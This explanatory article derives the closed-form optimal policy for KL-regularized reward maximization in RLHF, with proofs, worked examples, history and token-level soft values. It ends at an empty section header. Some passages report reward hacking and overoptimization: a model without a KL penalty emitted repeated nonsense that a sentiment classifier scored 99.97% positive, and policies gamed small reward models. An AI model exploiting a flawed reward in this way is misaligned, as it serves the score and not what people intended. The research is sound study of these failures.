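# KL-regularized reward maximization and its closed-form optimal policy

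## The objective: reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model

KL-regularized reward maximization fine-tunes a language model to maximize a numerical reward on the text it produces, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed starting model. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. The objective has an exact one-line solution, and much of the theory of RLHF starts from it.

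### A language model as a policy

A language model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens, so the model defines a distribution over complete responses y for each prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treat a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation, the whole response as the action, and π(y|x) as the probability of choosing that response.

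The reference policy, π_ref, is the starting model, usually one that has already learned from examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the report on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual sequence. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labelers. They then had labelers rank four to nine responses to the same prompt and trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning, using the model fine-tuned on demonstrations as the reference.

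A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x,y). It is trained so that the difference between two responses' scores estimates the log-odds that a labeler prefers the first. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Only differences matter, so the InstructGPT team could shift all scores to make the labelers' demonstrations average zero. In other settings, an automatic check provides the reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward E_π[r] is the average score of responses sampled from π.

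### KL divergence and its direction

The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between their two probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B, and the reference policy assigns each a probability of 0.5. A policy that assigns 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B then has a divergence from the reference of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

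Exchanging the two policies in the formula gives 0.511, so the order matters. In the order used here, dropping responses adds little to the divergence. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. More generally, a policy that discards a fraction m of the reference's probability and rescales the rest has a divergence of −ln(1 − m), which is 2.3 nats for discarding nine tenths. Adding responses that the reference rarely gives can increase the divergence much more. If the reference had given B one chance in a million and the new policy gave it one in two, the divergence would be 6.2 nats, and if the reference had given B no chance at all, it would be infinite. That is why Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, assumes that the reference policy gives positive probability to everything the new policy might produce. An ordinary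 language model meets this condition because its output layer gives every token some probability, however small. The penalty therefore keeps the new policy within what the reference model could plausibly write, but does much less to prevent a loss of variety.

The divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. Each token contributes the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities for it. Ziegler and colleagues let the divergence reach 10 nats when they trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful tone. The continuations were at most 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is an average of at least 0.4 per token. A thousand-token response reaches the same total by averaging 0.01 nats per token.

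### Reading β as a price

The objective puts the two quantities together:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The trainer looks for the policy with the highest J, averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence from the reference model. In practice, the trainer subtracts β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] from the score of each sampled response, and these deductions average to the KL term.

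Return to responses A and B, and let A score 1 and B score 0. The expected reward then equals the probability of A.

| Probability of A | KL from the reference (nats) | J at β = 1 | J at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the reference) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.62 | 0.029 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| 0.73 | 0.110 | 0.620 | 0.510 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.532 | 0.164 |
| 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.307 | −0.386 |

With a penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy gives A a probability of about 0.73, and with a coefficient of 2, about 0.62. However large the coefficient is, the best policy moves at least slightly away from the reference, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to it.

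β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues standardized their reward model's scores to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's samples, so their β is the penalty per nat of divergence, measured in standard deviations of reward. For summaries of news articles they set β to 0.1, so a gain of one standard deviation in reward offset the penalty for 10 nats. For summaries of Reddit posts they set it to 0.03, and the same gain offset the penalty for about 33 nats.

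A large β can also reduce final performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste et al. (2023) trained policies against small reward models and evaluated them with a much larger one that stood in for human preferences. After a while, the small model's score usually kept rising while the large model's score fell, which is called overoptimization. When a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and the KL penalty was the only safeguard, preventing this required raising β to 0.2, which substantially reduced final performance. When the researchers combined five reward models conservatively, a β of 0.01 was enough.

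### A price or a limit

A trainer could instead cap the divergence at some number of nats and maximize reward within that limit. For the ideal policy, the two formulations are equivalent. Suppose a policy maximizes J at some β and has divergence d. Any other policy with divergence at most d has a J no higher and a penalty no larger, so its expected reward is no higher either. The first policy therefore also maximizes expected reward under the limit d. In the table, β = 1 and a limit of 0.11 nats give the same policy.

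Conversely, every limit d that binds has a matching β. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and KL divergence is convex in them, so the best attainable reward rises more and more slowly as the limit loosens. The matching β is the slope of that reward with respect to the limit, taken at d. In the example, the limit stops binding at 0.69 nats, where the policy already answers A every time and a looser limit can't raise the reward. With many prompts, a single β corresponds to one limit on the average divergence, and the divergence is far larger on some prompts than on others.

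In practice, it matters whether one fixes β or a target divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller that, after each step, raised β if the divergence was above the target and lowered it if below, by at most 2%. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) similarly write that, for a related penalty, it is hard to find one coefficient that works across problems, or even throughout one run.

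### What happens without the penalty

If β is zero, the objective is just the expected reward, which is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. The optimal policy therefore never produces any other response, however good. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse.

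Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, rewarding it for continuations that a sentiment classifier rated as positive. It produced the same string of nonsense on passage after passage: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. When they added only a bonus for randomness, the model produced slightly more varied nonsense. The KL penalty combines that bonus with another for text to which the reference model assigns high probability, and the randomness bonus alone did not keep the text readable.

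The experiment shows two failures at once. The model wrote the same thing everywhere, which is distribution collapse, and what it wrote was gibberish, which is reward hacking. Reward hacking is the exploitation of a reward that departs from what people want, here a classifier that gave nonsense top scores. Collapse can happen even when the reward is right. Korbak and colleagues point out that with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the unpenalized optimum is still a model that only ever gives its single best answer. The reverse case, a wrong reward with a working penalty, occurred by accident in Ziegler and colleagues' work, when a bug flipped the sign of the reward during a training run. The model kept writing natural language because it was still penalized for leaving the reference model, but whatever the prompt, it wrote sexually explicit text, which the labelers had been told to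 rate very low.

A user may want only a single best answer from a translator or a summarizer, and Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for this. But they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a language model's single most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw on many samples do better. The case for a single answer is stronger for a task such as summarization than for open conversation, where identical answers are an obvious defect.

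### The fixed reference and PPO's limit on each update

Most early RLHF work maximized the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has its own limit on how far the policy can move. This limit is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but it applies to the distance from the policy before each update, not from the reference model. PPO samples a batch of responses from the current policy, estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and takes several gradient steps on that batch. If the policy changes too much during these steps, the estimates become unreliable. Schulman and colleagues, who introduced PPO, therefore clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing the ratio further doesn't improve the objective. They also tested a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new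 policies. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, the best KL penalty 0.74 and the best clipping 0.82.

Clipping and the KL penalty are more closely related than those scores suggest. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample exactly reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective. The two versions had indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks.

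Both versions, however, compare the new policy with the one just before it, so PPO limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model. Let κ be the coefficient on a PPO-style penalty KL(new ‖ old), as in *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026). If each update solved its own problem exactly, K updates would give the same policy as a single update from the starting model with coefficient κ/K, by the formula derived in the next section. As K grows, this effective coefficient falls to zero and the policy concentrates on the top-scoring responses. Only a penalty toward a fixed reference changes the policy that training converges to.

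The notation is also confusing because several papers on PPO use β for the coefficient on the KL penalty between successive policies. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first in that divergence, while the RLHF objective puts the new policy first.

### Origin and present use

The objective comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying near a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to sequence-generating models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for obeying rules of music theory. Their objective was reward divided by a constant, minus KL, which is J divided by β. They distinguished their fixed prior from the one in earlier work that used the previous iteration's policy.

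Ziegler and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human choices, and applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used it on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They wrote that the penalty encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and that it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In 2022, InstructGPT applied the objective to general instructions. Its main models were trained with an extra term for next-word prediction on pretraining text, to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks. The exact solution of J applies to the variant without that term.

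Reinforcement learning for reasoning has since added rewards from automatic checks of mathematics or code. Fan writes the same objective for human preferences and verifiable rewards, and says the two cases differ only in the source of r. He adds that many algorithms in use optimize surrogates that only approximate this objective. Examples are PPO-style training and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt.

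The case for the penalty is weaker when the reward comes from an automatic check. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one has no training data for the policy to stray from, so the second of Stiennon and colleagues' reasons mostly no longer applies. Collapse is also less severe, because every correct response earns the same score and the unpenalized objective doesn't distinguish among them. But dropping the penalty removes its constraint on everything the check ignores. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing else in the objective keeps the reasoning before it in readable language.

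## The closed-form optimal policy

For responses A and B, comparing the rows of a table was enough to find the best policy. A language model can give far more responses than any table could list, but a formula gives the best policy for any number of them. Take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by exp(r(x,y)/β), and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

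Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ), summed over all responses y

The total Z(x) is called the partition function, a term from statistical physics. It equals the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy. Reweighting a distribution by the exponential of a score and renormalizing is usually called exponential tilting.

The theorem is that π* is the only policy that maximizes J for the prompt x, and that the maximum is β log Z(x). For A and B with β = 1, the two products are 0.5 × e and 0.5 × 1, so π* gives A a probability of e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and β log Z(x) ≈ 0.620. Both values match the best row of the earlier table.

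### Proof from a single identity

The proof needs only algebra and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. The definition of π* gives, for each response, log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Substituting this into the KL divergence of an arbitrary policy π from π* gives

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So J reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at π*.

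KL divergence can't be negative because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*/π and averaging under π shows that −KL(π ‖ π*) is at most the sum of π* − π over the responses that π can produce, and that sum is at most zero.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the theorem from a more general equation. The equation gives the difference between any distribution's divergences from two differently tilted versions of the same reference. This difference depends only on the two partition functions and the distribution's average score. Leaving one version untilted gives the identity above.

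### The proof by Lagrange multipliers

Many derivations use calculus instead. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, treat the probabilities as variables, add a multiplier η for the constraint that they sum to 1, and set the derivative for each response to zero:

r(y) − β · [ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + η = 0

Solving for π(y) gives a constant times π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 makes the constant 1/Z. J is strictly concave in the probabilities, so this stationary point is the only maximum.

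The identity gives the exact value of J for every policy, which is the maximum minus β times the policy's KL divergence from π*. For example, a policy that always answers A has a divergence of −ln 0.731 = 0.313 from π*, so at β = 1 its J is 0.620 − 0.313 = 0.307, as in the table. Setting derivatives to zero finds only the best policy. The identity also avoids the problem that the derivative becomes infinite where a probability reaches zero.

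Since the shortfall is β times a divergence, J can be close to its maximum when β is small even if the policy is still far from π*. At β = 0.1, a policy one nat away from π* has a J only 0.1 units of reward below the maximum. Two runs can therefore reach nearly the same value of J with noticeably different distributions over responses.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof compares π* with every possible distribution over responses, so it assumes that the probability of each response can be set freely and separately for every prompt. A neural network's probabilities can't be set this way, because the same weights produce them for all responses to all prompts. The identity still holds for each policy the network can represent, so the best of these is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), averaged over prompts. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this policy is close to π*.

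Z must also be finite. A cap on response length guarantees this by making the number of possible responses finite. Without a cap, Z is still finite if the reward has an upper bound, as Dymetman notes. If Z is infinite, J has no maximum, which matters for reward hacking.

If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does π*, because zero times any exponential is zero. A language model gives no response exactly zero probability, but tilting can still multiply a response's probability by at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. Suppose that one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference policy produces the rewarded one once in a trillion samples. For π* to give that response a probability of one half, β would have to be about 0.036. Even then, a trainer who learns from samples would almost certainly never see the response and so could not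 reinforce it.

Finally, the reward must be a fixed number for each response, whatever the policy does. In one set of runs for *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) trained a model to find paths through a graph and gave each sampled path a bonus for taking a different route from the other samples in its group. The value of a route then depends on how often the policy takes it, so the formula no longer gives the optimum.

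### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 3, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The reference policy then has an expected reward of 0.40, and its most likely response has the lowest reward.

At β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.718 and 20.09. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 0.680 and 1.004, which sum to Z = 2.384. Dividing by Z gives π* = (0.294, 0.285, 0.421). The expected reward is 0.285 × 1 + 0.421 × 3 = 1.55, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.68 nats, so J = 1.55 − 0.68 = 0.87, which equals log Z. The table adds two other values of β.

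| Policy | Response 1 (reward 0) | Response 2 (reward 1) | Response 3 (reward 3) | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| π* at β = 4 | 0.621 | 0.285 | 0.094 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| π* at β = 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| π* at β = 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.9982 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.25 |

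At β = 0.25 the multipliers are 1, 55 and about 163,000, and the third response gets almost all the probability. The policy's divergence from the reference is close to ln 20 = 3.00 nats, the highest possible in this example, which a policy reaches by always giving the third response.

The second response gains probability as β falls from 4 and then almost disappears. Differentiating log π*(y) with respect to 1/β gives r(y) − E_π*[r], so as β falls, a response gains probability only while its reward is above the current average. The average reaches the second response's reward of 1 at β = 1.54, where that response's probability peaks at 0.31. Lowering β therefore first moves probability from bad responses to mediocre ones, and then from mediocre ones to the best.

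### Properties of the solution

Several facts about π* follow from dividing its probabilities for two responses, because Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ]/β )

This ratio depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged and raises the maximum of J by the same constant. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

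π* depends on the rewards and β only through their ratio, so scaling up the rewards has the same effect as lowering β. When one response's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds against the other are e (about 2.718) times what they are under the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues used β values of 0.1 and 0.03, at which a reward advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and 300 trillion, respectively.

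If two responses have equal rewards, the odds between them are the same under π* as under the reference policy, at every β. The probability that π* gives a group of responses with the same reward r is therefore the group's reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z. Song and Zhu test the formula on such groups because they can estimate a group's probability by counting samples, while most individual responses never occur twice.

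As β grows without limit, every multiplier approaches 1 and π* approaches the reference policy. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the highest-reward responses the reference can produce. If several tie, they keep their reference proportions. As β falls from infinity to zero, the maximum of J rises from the reference's average reward to the highest attainable reward, or from 0.40 to 3 in the example.

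The policy approaches the second limit quickly. Song and Zhu show that, for small β, the expected reward falls short of the highest reward by about Δ · b · exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between the two highest rewards and b is the reference probability of the second-best option divided by that of the best. In the example, Δ is 2 and b is 0.25/0.05 = 5, so at β = 0.25 the formula gives a shortfall of 0.0034. The exact value is 0.0036.

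### Right or wrong rewards

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the only effect of training to the optimal policy is to multiply the odds of answering each prompt correctly by exp(1/β).

Suppose the reference answers correctly 20% of the time, using one method in 15% of all samples and another in 5%, and β is 0.5. The reference's odds of a correct answer are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The optimal policy multiplies these odds by e² = 7.39, which gives 1.85, or a 65% chance of success. The two methods now account for 49% and 16% of samples, so the first is still three times as common as the second. The wrong answers also keep their proportions to one another, although their total falls from 80% to 35%.

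The same multiplier adds little to the success rate on hard prompts. If the reference succeeds once in a thousand attempts, π* at β = 0.5 succeeds about seven times in a thousand. When all prompts share one β, the success rate rises most on prompts where the reference already succeeds fairly often but not always.

This optimum keeps the proportions among correct answers, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that a related training method, self-distillation, does not. In self-distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher, which is a copy of the model with a correct answer as a demonstration in its prompt. With an added KL penalty, the optimal student is again a tilted reference, but the exponent measures how much more probable a response becomes once the model has seen the demonstration. This increase usually differs between correct answers, and it is often larger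 for common ones because the demonstrations tend to resemble them.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the difference on a toy problem with 100 possible actions in four equal blocks, two of which earned a reward. Reinforcement learning with GRPO kept using both rewarded blocks at every positive β they tried, while self-distillation settled on the block that the starting policy slightly favored, regardless of β. On the graph task, where they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the self-distilled model again used the fewest kinds of route. The GRPO model's variety was also fairly low, but the bonus for different routes raised it substantially. Reinforcement learning can thus lose variety that its optimal policy would keep, which they attribute to the optimization process. They also note that trainers don't always include an explicit KL penalty, and that the formula describes runs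 without one only loosely.

### Moving the reference

Some trainers run several rounds and replace the reference policy with the latest model after each one. Each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the policy by exp(r/β), up to normalization, so after T such rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(T·r/β). As with PPO's successive updates, this is the same policy that a single round from the original reference would reach with coefficient β/T. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 therefore give the policy in the table's last row.

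A trainer who checks only the divergence from the latest reference can miss how far the model has moved from the original one. In those four rounds, the successive divergences are 0.68, 0.49, 0.08 and 0.01 nats, so the process appears to be settling down. They add up to 1.25 nats, but the final policy is 2.98 nats from the original reference.

Real training rounds don't fully reach their optimum, and Song and Zhu measured how far they fall short. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model, on two small planning tasks. In one, the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other, which of twelve steps to take next in checking a physics solution. Each choice had a preset reward that the prompt didn't reveal. They ran eight rounds with a coefficient of 0.375, reset the reference after each, and sampled the model 4,096 times in each situation to estimate how often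 it made each choice.

If each round had reached its optimum, the eighth model would have matched a single round at 0.375/8 = 0.047. To find the coefficient that the models actually matched, Song and Zhu used another consequence of the formula. For optimal policies π₁ and π₂ at coefficients β₁ and β₂, the two KL divergences between them add up to a simple product:

KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) = (1/β₂ − 1/β₁) · ( E_π₂[r] − E_π₁[r] )

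The left side is never negative, so this equation also proves that lowering β never lowers the expected reward. For pairs of rounds, the equation gave an effective coefficient about 3.0 times the ideal one on the first task and 3.5 times on the second, so the models had moved roughly a third as far as the formula allows. In further runs on the first task with a coefficient of 1.5 or more, where the optimal change per round is smaller, the ratio was close to 1. Song and Zhu attribute the gap at lower coefficients to the limited number of updates and samples.

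With the fitted coefficient, the formula predicted fairly well which choices became more or less common. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.76 on the first task and 0.89 on the second. Because the coefficient was fitted to the same runs, these correlations test the pattern of the changes more than their size. The tasks also had only 7 and 4 options per situation, so every option came up often in the samples, which is far from true of long free-form responses.

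### Several references at once

A trainer may want the policy to stay near several models, for instance ones that are strong in different fields. The penalty then becomes β · Σ αᵢ · KL(π ‖ π_ref,i), with positive weights αᵢ that sum to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref,1(y|x)^α₁ · π_ref,2(y|x)^α₂ · … · exp( r(x,y)/β )

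The weighted average of the log-ratios log(π/π_ref,i) equals log π minus the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean of the references. The penalties therefore combine into a single penalty toward the normalized mean, and the original theorem applies. The maximum of J is β times the logarithm of the sum over responses of the unnormalized geometric mean times exp(r/β).

A geometric mean favors responses that are plausible under all the references. With two equally weighted references, a response with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01 gets √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.02 before normalization. A response with probabilities 0.5 and 10⁻⁸ gets only 0.00007, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.25. If any reference gives a response zero probability, so does π*. The combined policy can therefore produce only responses that every reference can produce, and adding a reference can only remove responses.

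Both the exponential and the geometric mean come from the direction of the KL divergence. If the penalty is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead, the best policy is β · π_ref(y)/(C − r(y)), where the trainer has to solve for the constant C that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three responses above at β = 1, C is 3.08 and the policy is (0.228, 0.120, 0.652). With several references, their weighted arithmetic mean replaces the geometric mean, so the policy can produce any response that at least one reference can.

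### Where the result comes from

The formula for π* is much older than language models. In statistical physics, a system at a given temperature occupies each of its states with a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), when energy and temperature are in the same units. With the negative of the reward as energy, β as temperature and a uniform reference, this is π*. The statement about the maximum is the Gibbs variational principle, which Rodríguez Gálvez, in *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma*, traces to J. W. Gibbs in 1902. In the notation used here, it states that for any function g of the response with a finite average of exp(g),

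log E_π_ref[ exp(g) ] = the largest value of E_π[g] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) over all policies π

Setting g = r/β and multiplying by β gives max J = β log Z. The Donsker–Varadhan lemma of 1975 conversely expresses KL(π ‖ π_ref) as the largest value of E_π[g] − log E_π_ref[exp(g)] over all functions g. Skoglund proves it in his lecture slides, *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning*, with the same identity that proves the theorem here.

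Control theorists reached the exponential form by a different route. Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005) studies how to steer a system subject to random noise when the cost of steering grows with the square of the force applied. It shows that the lowest expected cost from a given point is −λ times the logarithm of a sum over all possible paths, each weighted by exp(−cost/λ). This is the counterpart of β log Z, with costs in place of rewards. The derivation requires the noise variance in each direction to be inversely proportional to the cost of steering in that direction, with λ setting the proportion. Kappen credits the logarithmic substitution used in the derivation to Schrödinger's work on quantum mechanics, and its first use in control to earlier authors.

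Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2007) made the KL divergence the explicit cost of control, whereas Kappen's statement of the problem doesn't include it. A Markov decision problem is a model in which an agent moves between states and its actions influence which state comes next. Todorov let the agent rescale the transition probabilities freely, with a control cost equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones. Using Lagrange multipliers, he found that the best choice multiplies each original probability by exp(−v), where v is the expected future cost from the next state, and renormalizes. As in the theorem, a transition that was impossible before stays impossible. The problems are called linearly solvable because the equation for the future costs, which is usually nonlinear, becomes linear in exp(−v). In 2012 Theodorou and Todorov connected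 these problems with Kappen's, according to the history in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025).

A third line of work has no reference policy and rewards randomness instead. In *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) aimed to predict human behavior from a small number of examples. His principle chooses the most random model that matches chosen features of the examples, in settings where information arrives step by step. The result is the theorem's special case with a uniform reference. If there are k possible responses, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is log k minus the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), so J equals expected reward plus β times entropy, minus the constant β log k. The same objective underlies maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which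 is widely used outside language modeling.

Dymetman writes that research on fine-tuning language models "largely rediscovered these results independently". He lists a 2021 paper by Khalifa and colleagues that used the tilted distribution as a target for controlled text generation, two 2022 papers by Korbak and colleagues, and the 2023 paper on Direct Preference Optimization, which turned the formula into a training method. He co-authored the Khalifa paper and one of the Korbak papers. The rediscovery was not entirely independent, because Jaques and colleagues had taken their objective directly from KL control. Dymetman credits Korbak and colleagues with clearly stating that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), the identity that proves the theorem.

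## From the formula to a working model: tokens, soft values and approximations

For any given response, a trainer can compute π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), which is its probability under π* up to the constant Z(x). Sampling responses from π* is much harder. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ responses of just 20 tokens. Even knowing Z(x) would not be enough, because a language model chooses one token at a time and the formula gives probabilities only for complete responses.

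### The token-level policy

Let s be the prompt and the tokens written so far, and let a be a candidate next token. To sample from π*, the model must choose a with the probability that a response from π* continues with a, given that it begins with s. This equals the total π* probability of responses that begin with s followed by a, divided by the total π* probability of responses that begin with s.

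Each total is the reference probability of the beginning, times the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations of it, divided by Z. In the ratio, Z cancels. What remains depends on one quantity, the soft value:

V*(s) = β log E[ exp( r(x,y)/β ) ], averaged over the reference policy's continuations of s

Let Q*(s,a) be the soft value of s with a appended. The optimal policy for a single token is then

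π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( [ Q*(s,a) − V*(s) ]/β )

Before the first token, V* is β log Z(x), the maximum of J. After the last token, it is the reward. In between, it is the highest J the model can still attain from that point, because the theorem applies to continuations as well as whole responses. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response cancels the intermediate soft values and recovers the original formula.

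Because the token probabilities must sum to 1, exp(V*(s)/β) is the average of exp(Q*(s,a)/β) over next tokens a drawn from the reference policy. This is the linear equation from Todorov's control problems, with rewards in place of costs. It could be solved backward from the ends of all responses, but there are far too many responses to do this.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) derives the same policy by treating text generation as a Markov decision process in which each token is an action. It allows a reward at every token and adds that reward to Q*. Its Q* also includes β log π_ref, so the policy formula is the shorter exp((Q* − V*)/β).

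### A two-token example

Suppose the reference policy starts a response with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. A always leads to a reward of 1. After B, the reference policy's continuation earns a reward of 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. B's average reward is therefore 0.3, so a trainer who compared average rewards would steer the model toward A.

At β = 1, A's soft value is 1 and B's is log(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × e³) = log 2.909 = 1.07. The optimal policy therefore chooses B slightly more often than A, with probability 2.909/(2.718 + 2.909) = 0.52.

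B's soft value is so far above its average reward because the model can change what it writes after B. It raises the probability of the good continuation from 0.1 to 0.69, which brings the expected reward to 2.07 with a KL penalty of 1.00 nats. Subtracting the penalty from the expected reward gives the soft value of 1.07.

How much this flexibility is worth depends on β. At β = 4, the soft value of B is 0.42 and the optimal policy chooses B with probability 0.46. At β = 0.25, the soft value is 2.42 and the probability is above 0.99. As β falls, the soft value, like the maximum of J, rises from the average reward of the reference's continuations toward the highest reward among them.

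### Why an immediate score is not enough

Multiplying each token's probability by the exponential of an immediate score for that token and renormalizing at every step does not generally give the optimal policy, even if the scores along each response add up to its reward. Suppose token A scores 1, token B scores 0, and the continuation after B scores 3 or 0. The probabilities this method gives A and B don't reflect the 3 that could follow B.

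| First-token rule at β = 1 | Probability of B | Probability of the response worth 3 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy throughout | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Tilt by immediate score | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Tilt by average reward | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| Tilt by soft value (π*) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 1.03 |

All three tilted policies treat the continuation after B the same way, so they differ only in the first token. Tilting by immediate scores renormalizes at each step, so it divides the response that starts with A by 1.86 and those that start with B by 1.86 × 2.91 = 5.41. The correct formula divides every response by the same Z, 2.81. Immediate scores give the right policy only when the step-by-step normalizers have the same product along every path, for example when the choices are independent of one another.

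An immediate score can still help prepare a model for reinforcement learning, as Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *GIFT*. They train the model on demonstrations, but each token's target is the base model's distribution with a bonus for the demonstrated token, instead of that token alone. They call this target a surrogate for the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. After the same reinforcement learning stage, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6% on six reasoning and coding benchmarks with this preparation and 55.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. This result supports using the method for initialization, since softer targets leave more variety to explore, but it isn't evidence that the target is π*.

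The average-reward row in the table is correct for a different problem, in which an outside tool, such as a search engine, determines what follows B. For example, if the tool returns something worth 3 with probability 0.1, the model can't change the tool's probabilities, so the value of B is the ordinary average, 0.3, and the best probability of B is 0.33. The response-level formula no longer holds, since it would require the tool to return the good result 69% of the time. Zhong and colleagues' link between π* and the reward of a whole response likewise assumes that each token fully determines the next state.

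### Policy gradients on the penalized reward

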